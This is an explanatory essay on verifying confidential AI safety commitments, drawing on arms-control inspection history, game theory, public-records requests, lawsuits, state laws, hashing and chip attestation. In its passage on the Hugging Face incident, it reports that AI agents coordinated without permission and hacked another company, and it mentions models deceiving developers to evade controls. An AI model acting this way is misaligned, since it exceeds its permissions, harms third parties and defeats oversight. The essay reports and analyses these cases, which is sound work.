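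In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city, and in 1994 the group published a map in *Science* showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, the direction the wind had blown shortly before the outbreak. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the germs. The American suspicion was correct, but confirming it took 13 years and people with access to the city.

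In the yellow rain dispute, Meselson's side had the stronger case. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the poisons on plant samples.

Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen that bees had digested. In Thailand in 1984, they watched wild honeybees produce showers of yellow droppings. British and US Army laboratories found none of the poisons in further samples. Defenders of the charge, which the United States has never withdrawn, reply that the poisons could have decayed before testing and that the bees don't explain the reported illnesses. Most outside scientists who have studied the case think the evidence for an attack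 is very weak, though some refugees may have suffered attacks with other chemicals.

The accusers had made too little effort to find out how often yellow spots appear without an attack. Without that figure, they couldn't tell how much more likely the spots were if there had been an attack than if there hadn't.

### A small inspection game

Most of these cases concern what an observer should believe after seeing something suspicious. In the 1960s, mathematicians working on arms control began to study how often an observer should look in the first place. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published one of the first such analyses in 1962.

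This small version uses invented numbers. A country decides whether to cheat, and a monitor decides whether to inspect. The monitor loses 1 by inspecting, and an inspection always catches cheating in time to prevent harm. If cheating goes undetected, the monitor loses 10 and the country gains 2. If the country is caught, it loses 8.

| | Country complies | Country cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inspects | Monitor −1, country 0 | Monitor −1, country −8 |
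| Monitor does not inspect | Monitor 0, country 0 | Monitor −10, country +2 |

If the monitor always inspects, the country complies and the inspections waste money. If the monitor then stops inspecting, the country cheats. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best to be unpredictable.

If the monitor inspects with probability p, cheating brings the country an average of 2 × (1 − p) − 8 × p, which is zero when p is 0.2. If the country cheats with probability q, the monitor loses an average of 10 × q by not inspecting. When q is 0.1, that equals the loss from inspecting. In equilibrium, the monitor inspects 20% of the time and the country cheats 10% of the time.

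If the penalty for cheating rises from 8 to 18, the monitor needs to inspect only 10% of the time, but the country still cheats 10% of the time because that rate depends on the monitor's costs. The monitor can do better by publicly committing to inspect slightly more often than the equilibrium requires, provided the country believes the announcement. With the original penalty of 8 and inspections 21% of the time, cheating loses the country 0.1 on average, so it complies. The mathematician Michael Maschler worked out this advantage in 1966.

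Inspections that sometimes miss cheating have to be more frequent to deter it. If each inspection catches cheating only half the time, the monitor needs to inspect more than 40% of the time. If each catches it less than a fifth of the time, even constant inspection isn't enough.

Outsiders checking whether an AI company keeps its confidential commitments are weak monitors of this kind. They can look as often as they like, but each look is unlikely to reveal a breach. The company may also lose much less from exposure than a country would. If it lost only 2, the same as it would gain from cheating, the overall chance of being caught would have to exceed one half to deter cheating.

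### When checking reveals too much

More intrusive inspections would catch more cheating, but they might also reveal where the inspected country is vulnerable. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tradeoff prevents many agreements both sides would otherwise want.

Suppose a monitor requires at least a 50% chance of catching a breach, and the agreement is worth 5 to the inspected country. All the numbers in this example are invented.

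| Access | Chance of catching a breach | Cost to the country of what the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scheduled visits | 0.4 | 3 |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 0.8 | 9 |

Only unrestricted visits would satisfy the monitor, but they would harm the country more than the agreement would benefit it. The two sides therefore sign nothing, even though both would like the limit. They could agree if they found a way to hide unrelated secrets during visits that reduced the harm from unrestricted access from 9 to 4.

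How bad the problem is depends on the technology. Daley summarises a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biological weapons. A silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with civilian life, so inspectors can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and an inspector who checks it could also learn a company's trade secrets.

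Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, American inspectors worked permanently outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Hafemeister reports that for ten days in March 1990 the Soviet Union refused to let them X-ray missiles leaving the factory, because it objected to American procedures. The Americans changed the procedures and the X-rays resumed. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

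Even these inspections missed 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered, held by three of Moscow's allies. The United States discovered them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s. The three countries were not parties to the treaty, so its inspectors had no reason to visit them. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. But the violation was harder to establish than the missiles' existence, because the Soviet Union said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect.

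### What researchers propose for AI

Several researchers have applied this history to possible treaties on AI, including Mauricio Baker in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker focuses on AI systems whose development needs thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can find and count chips. He is fairly optimistic, and thinks preparation could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear arms control managed. This would include developing affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and setting up a basic inspection system that governments could quickly extend.

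*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and co-authors, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by how much cooperation each needs.

| Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Permission to enter | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
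| Rules about hardware | Chips that report their location or how they are used |

They also describe how a country could evade each method. For instance, a data centre's heat and electricity use may reveal that it exists, but a government could put it underground or attach it to an ordinary factory. Their methods that need little cooperation are the closest to what private outsiders can do, though getting customs records and financial intelligence usually requires a state's powers.

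*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could probably verify many of the international AI agreements it considers without speculative advances in technology, though some methods still need substantial development. The methods would work best with the cooperation of the states and companies under inspection.

Daley is more cautious. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computing, and monitors check the declarations. Daley thinks the familiar problems would make each other worse. Fearing espionage, each side would restrict what it shares, which would leave doubts about compliance. Opponents at home would use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of espionage. AI could speed this up by making it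 easier to extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when a country handed it over.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should receive proof of compliance in a form that reveals as little else as possible, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The article also recommends that both sides test methods together before negotiating, as seismologists did for about two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

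Limits on computing power are also imperfect. A more efficient training method can produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, and a finished model can become more capable if it spends longer reasoning about each question. A country could therefore comply fully and still build a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

These proposals mostly concern agreements between states about training AI models. They would be little help in checking whether a company gave CAISI a model 30 days before release, because handing over a model doesn't require a new data centre or anything else a satellite could see.

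### Where the comparison breaks down

| | US–Soviet agreements | Confidential AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public | Unpublished, or public only in part |
| Observers | States with satellites and spies | Mostly journalists, researchers and customers |
| Interference with monitoring | Banned by the 1972 agreements | Usually allowed |
| Complaints | A standing commission under the 1972 agreements | No agreed forum open to outsiders |
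| Conduct to check | Launchers, radars, explosions | Access, dates, software and internal decisions |

The greatest difference between arms control treaties and confidential AI commitments is that outsiders cannot read the commitments. American analysts could call the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation because they knew where the treaty allowed radars. If the treaty had been secret, an outsider with the same photograph could have said only that the Soviet Union was building a large radar in Siberia. Much of the evidence about AI companies similarly shows what a company is doing, but not whether that breaks a commitment.

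Outside observers of AI companies are also weaker than the governments that monitored arms treaties. The US government could pay for satellites and refuse to sign a new treaty until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, but a watchdog group that suspects an AI company can do little more than write to it and publish the reply. Private experts still have some advantages. Independent seismologists used open data to challenge the US government's yield estimates and were largely right, partly because they had no official position to defend.

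AI companies have made no general promise to avoid interfering with outside monitoring. They can block the Internet Archive, hide log probabilities or refuse the one-token requests that the cheapest test needs. A company that wanted to be believed could promise to keep such measurements possible, with an exception for genuine security problems, much as the 1972 agreements allowed normal construction to continue.

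Software is harder to count than missile silos, but some AI commitments include countable limits, such as xAI's published maximum score on a test of lying. A 30-day testing period would be just as easy to count if the company published the dates and the agreement's definition of the model. Vague promises of "close collaboration" would give outsiders nothing to count even if every document became public.

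The lesson of the test-ban case that carries over best is that a constant measured in one setting may not hold in another. OpenAI publishes long system cards and often names its outside testers. If an outsider uses those cards to estimate how often a compliant company mentions government testing, then applies that rate to a developer that publishes two pages, the second company will look guilty for the same reason that Soviet tests looked too large. The outsider would need a few cases in which that developer is known to have complied, to learn what its documents normally leave out.

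Companies and governments could supply those cases by publishing the full dates of some past tests once the models are old enough for the details to do no harm. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged similar information in the late 1980s, when the Soviets disclosed the yields of five earlier explosions. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release the figures to the public, even though the Soviet Union had agreed to their publication, and a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit failed to obtain them.

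## How can a suspicion be confirmed or refuted?

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) are one of several ways to obtain records that a company or government would rather keep private. The Intercept used FOIA to get AI companies' military contracts, but requests for the yields of Soviet nuclear tests did not get them published.

| Means | Who can use it | What it reaches | A recent result |
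|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records request | Anyone | Records that government agencies hold | An index of 30 withheld records, after 84 days |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoena | The commission | Company documents and sworn testimony | No published findings yet |
| Court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Documents and testimony relevant to the claims | An account of an internal OpenAI memo, after about 15 months |
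| Securities filing | A company selling shares to the public | Facts that matter to investors | A new warning about Anthropic's own safety threshold, after one week |
| Voluntary investigation | Whoever the company invites | Whatever the company shares | Two reports on the Hugging Face hack, after about six weeks |

### Public-records requests

A request to a US agency costs little. Protect Democracy offered in its original request to pay up to $100 if an agency refused to waive its fees. Agencies normally have 20 business days to respond, but they often miss the deadline. Protect Democracy says the Office of the National Cyber Director replied after ten days that it would need longer because of "limited resources". The group's lawsuit over the White House framework has so far produced only the index.

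FOIA covers only records that federal agencies hold. A request could produce CAISI's copy of a testing agreement or an email recording the day a model arrived, but not a company's internal policy unless an agency has a copy.

The exemption for confidential business information is also broad. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that it applies at least when a company customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company that never discusses its testing dates therefore strengthens the legal case for keeping them secret. The case for secrecy is weaker for terms that government officials wrote.

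An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if admitting its existence would reveal something protected. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. The agency is supposed to give the same answer whether or not the record exists, so the answer is not evidence of a secret agreement.

Narrow requests are harder to refuse. For example, a request only for the date on which an institute received a model that is already on sale gives officials little secrecy to protect. The same approach could work in Britain, where government departments normally have 20 working days to answer.

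### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can demand records from companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October, the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. Axios, citing one unnamed person, reported that the demands were more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further on the investigation, which began in the summer.

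These demands could cover emails and test logs showing when a government tester received a model. The FTC can also question executives under oath, and Axios's source said the agency planned to.

However, the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, not broken promises to governments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, for example, announced closer collaboration with the US government on "new pre-release testing". If a company published a statement like that and then did not do the testing, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. The FTC would find it much harder to build a deception case on a promise that customers never heard about.

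If the FTC investigates, the public may learn little for a long time. Under federal law, documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena in such an investigation are exempt from public-records requests, and the agency can close a case without publishing a report. The first public detail may come from a company's objection, because the FTC normally publishes petitions to limit or cancel its demands.

An earlier FTC inquiry did reveal some terms of confidential agreements. In January 2024 the agency ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to provide information about their AI partnerships within 45 days, according to Executive Gov. A year later, FTC staff published a report that described terms such as investors' rights to a share of revenue. That inquiry used the agency's power to study markets, and such studies generally end in a report, though it can take years (Claims Journal,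 2025). The 2026 investigation may not produce a report.

### Lawsuits

Someone who sues an AI company can demand relevant documents from it and question its staff under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, and about 15 months later the public could read testimony from Ilya Sutskever. He discussed a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, in which he accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying to colleagues.

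Discovery can therefore expose documents written for a handful of people. But the memo was mainly about how Altman ran the company, and its accusations aren't proof, so it is very weak evidence about whether OpenAI kept any particular safety commitment.

Most documents that the two sides exchange never become public. Judges often seal trade secrets, and a settlement usually ends the exchange. Critics can sue only if they have suffered a legal injury themselves, so a journalist or a worried customer normally can't sue a company over a promise it made to CAISI. State governments have wider powers. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and other states sued on 14 October over the safety of ChatGPT. These cases could reveal internal test records if the records are relevant to the states' claims.

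### Anthropic's filings for investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Investors can sue if it misstates or omits something important, so a claim in the filing is usually more credible than the same claim in a blog post.

Anthropic filed its first public version on 26 October 2026 and an amended one on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a warning added in the amended version, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out themselves, because the warning is based partly on internal estimates. They can now watch for the extra safeguards that the policy requires once the definition is met.

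Companies' filings for investors are a less promising place to look for agreements with governments. Companies have to file important contracts outside their ordinary business, but they can black out terms that don't matter to investors and that they keep private. They may not have to file a testing agreement that involves no payment.

The filings describe how Anthropic makes its decisions. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an internal team studies how useful each model would be to hackers before it is released, and that the company decides case by case whether to delay or restrict it. Outsiders can check very little about this process, because almost any decision would be consistent with it.

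Enforcement is difficult too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, has the right to elect most of the board. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year and keep that share throughout the case.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could make it a political target. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in the risk section of a filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that any official had threatened Anthropic.

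Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If so, the safety pledges it did include in the filing deserve a little more trust. According to Mowshowitz, one of these is to let in embedded evaluators, even though Anthropic wants other measures for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

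### What three state laws require

SB 53, the California law behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making materially false statements about whether they comply. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

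The law also requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model and to say in it how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. An omission is therefore more informative than it used to be, because the developer can no longer blame a lack of space. But the law doesn't require the developer to disclose when the evaluators got the model, and it doesn't cover a promise to CAISI that isn't in the framework.

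Some information goes only to officials. Developers must regularly send California's emergency-services office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Outsiders can't tell from release dates when that internal use took place. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state exempts both kinds of report from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, beginning in 2027.

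The definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that harmed only computers might not have to be reported, so the absence of a report wouldn't show that nothing had gone wrong.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An outsider can see that something is missing, and the attorney general can later compare the unredacted text with what the company did.

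The law also protects employees who report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A company can't use a contract to prevent such reports, as OpenAI's old exit agreement might have done. These particular protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. They would probably have covered someone in David Robinson's job at OpenAI, but perhaps not a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon. They also don't cover disclosures to newspapers, so investigators may learn what these employees know without the public finding out.

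New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can read internal records could settle questions that outsiders can't answer by comparing system cards.

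The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on the quarterly revenue that Rijo reports. The threat of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

### The reports on the Hugging Face incident

A company can also open its records voluntarily. On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. According to Protect Democracy's summary, the report reconstructed the incident, explained why the safeguards had failed and set out planned improvements.

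METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published a separate analysis the same day. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what AI agents wrote and did, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated without permission and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Outsiders could not have counted these agents from the evidence available to Hugging Face alone.

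The transcripts were good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. If it had left some out, accidentally or deliberately, the investigators might not have been able to tell. Transcripts also show little about what managers knew. To judge whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules, an investigator would also need dated staff messages, monitoring alerts and records of who approved what.

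This case was also unusually favourable to voluntary disclosure. Another company had discovered the attack, so OpenAI couldn't keep it quiet and had a strong reason to explain itself. A company that misses a private testing deadline doesn't face that pressure, because the only outsiders who know may be officials who have agreed not to talk.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the text

A company and a government could make a secret agreement easier to check later by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code.

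SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 64-character code beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the code begins ef537f25. Changing "14 days" to "4 days" in an agreement would alter its code just as thoroughly.

Suppose CAISI and a company publish the hash of their agreement on 1 March. Two years later, somebody releases or leaks the text. Anyone can run it through the same hash function, and if the hashes match, it is the text the parties had in March. Neither party can quietly swap in a more convenient version or dismiss an accurate leak as a forgery.

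A plain hash can reveal a confidential detail. An outsider who knows all the wording except the number of days can hash 365 versions in a moment and see which one matches. The parties can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until they release the text. But a leaker would then need the random number as well as the text to show that the text matches the hash.

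The larger weakness is that a hash proves only that a text existed. The parties may never release the text, or may have changed it in an unhashed side letter. A company acting alone could publish hashes of several promises and later reveal whichever one it had kept. Requiring both parties to publish a single, numbered hash for each agreement and amendment would make this harder. A released text that matched its hash still wouldn't show whether the company did what it promised.

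### Dates, renewed statements and auditors

A simpler measure is to publish the names of the parties to an agreement and the relevant dates, but not the terms. For each model, a testing institute could disclose when it received the final version and when the company released the model. If the institute published these dates only after the release, rivals would learn nothing about unreleased products.

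Suppose the intervals for a company's last five models were 31, 33, 30, 35 and 12 days. An outsider could reasonably guess that the agreement requires about 30 days and ask what happened with the fifth. The company might have broken the agreement, renegotiated it, or obtained an exception for a minor update. An outsider can't tell which from the dates alone, and if a company were consistently late, no interval would stand out.

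Another option is a statement that its author renews regularly for as long as it is true. Internet companies have used such statements, called "warrant canaries", to hint at secret government orders they can't disclose. The discussion site Reddit stated in early 2015 that it had never received certain secret national-security requests. The statement was missing from its next annual report, in 2016. Readers guessed that Reddit had received at least one such request but couldn't tell what kind or how many, and Reddit's chief executive wrote that he had been advised not to comment.

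A testing institute could state every month that each company had given it the access it was promised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statement would disappear with probability 0.8 after a breach and 0.1 otherwise, perhaps because a new lawyer disliked it. If the probability of a breach was 0.05 beforehand, the disappearance would raise it to about 0.30. That is a good reason to ask questions, but not to accuse anyone. If the statement covered several companies, its disappearance also wouldn't show which one to ask.

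The regular statement that a company is keeping its promise should come from the tester, because a company that breaks its promise can keep renewing its own statement. But the tester needs the company's goodwill to keep getting models to test. A government that wants secrecy could also order the tester to stop publishing the statement, or perhaps to continue, and then nobody could trust it.

An independent auditor could read the secret terms, compare them with the company's records and publish only a "yes" or "no" on whether the company kept its commitments. This would answer the question outsiders care about most while protecting nearly all the details. How much a "yes" should reassure outsiders depends on how often the auditor misses breaches. If the probability of a breach is 0.2 before the audit and the auditor never wrongly reports one, a "yes" lowers that probability only to 0.11 when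 the auditor misses half of breaches, but to about 0.02 when it misses one in ten.

Auditors whom the company pays and can replace may be reluctant to answer "no". They also have to interpret unclear terms, and a one-word answer doesn't show how they did. In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, an auditor who counted a public preview as deployment could have answered "no", while one who didn't could have answered "yes" from the same records. Publishing the auditor's definitions with the verdict would help, if the definitions aren't also confidential.

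### Chips that identify the model

These measures rely on people reporting honestly. If a company has promised that the model it sells is the one the testers examined, hardware could supply some of the evidence that API tests can't.

Some processors can run software in a protected area and produce a signed description of it. This is called remote attestation, and for an AI model it could work as follows:

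1. The testers record a hash of the model's weights and of the software that runs it.
2. When the company loads a model onto its server, the processor calculates the same kind of hash.
3. A customer sends the server a random number.
4. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it.
5. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with the testers' record.

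The random number stops the company from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the customer has strong evidence that this server has loaded the tested model, even without seeing its weights.

However, the company owns the servers and can physically tamper with them. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracted signing keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could sign a false description. The attack required physical access to the machine, which an AI company or its cloud provider has.

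Attestation also covers only what the processor measures. A company could run the tested model but switch off a separate safety filter on another machine, or send some customers to servers that don't offer attestation. Even a small, legitimate software fix produces a new hash, which the testers would have to approve. Attestation couldn't show whether the testers got the model 30 days before its release or the day before, unless they had also published when they recorded its hash.
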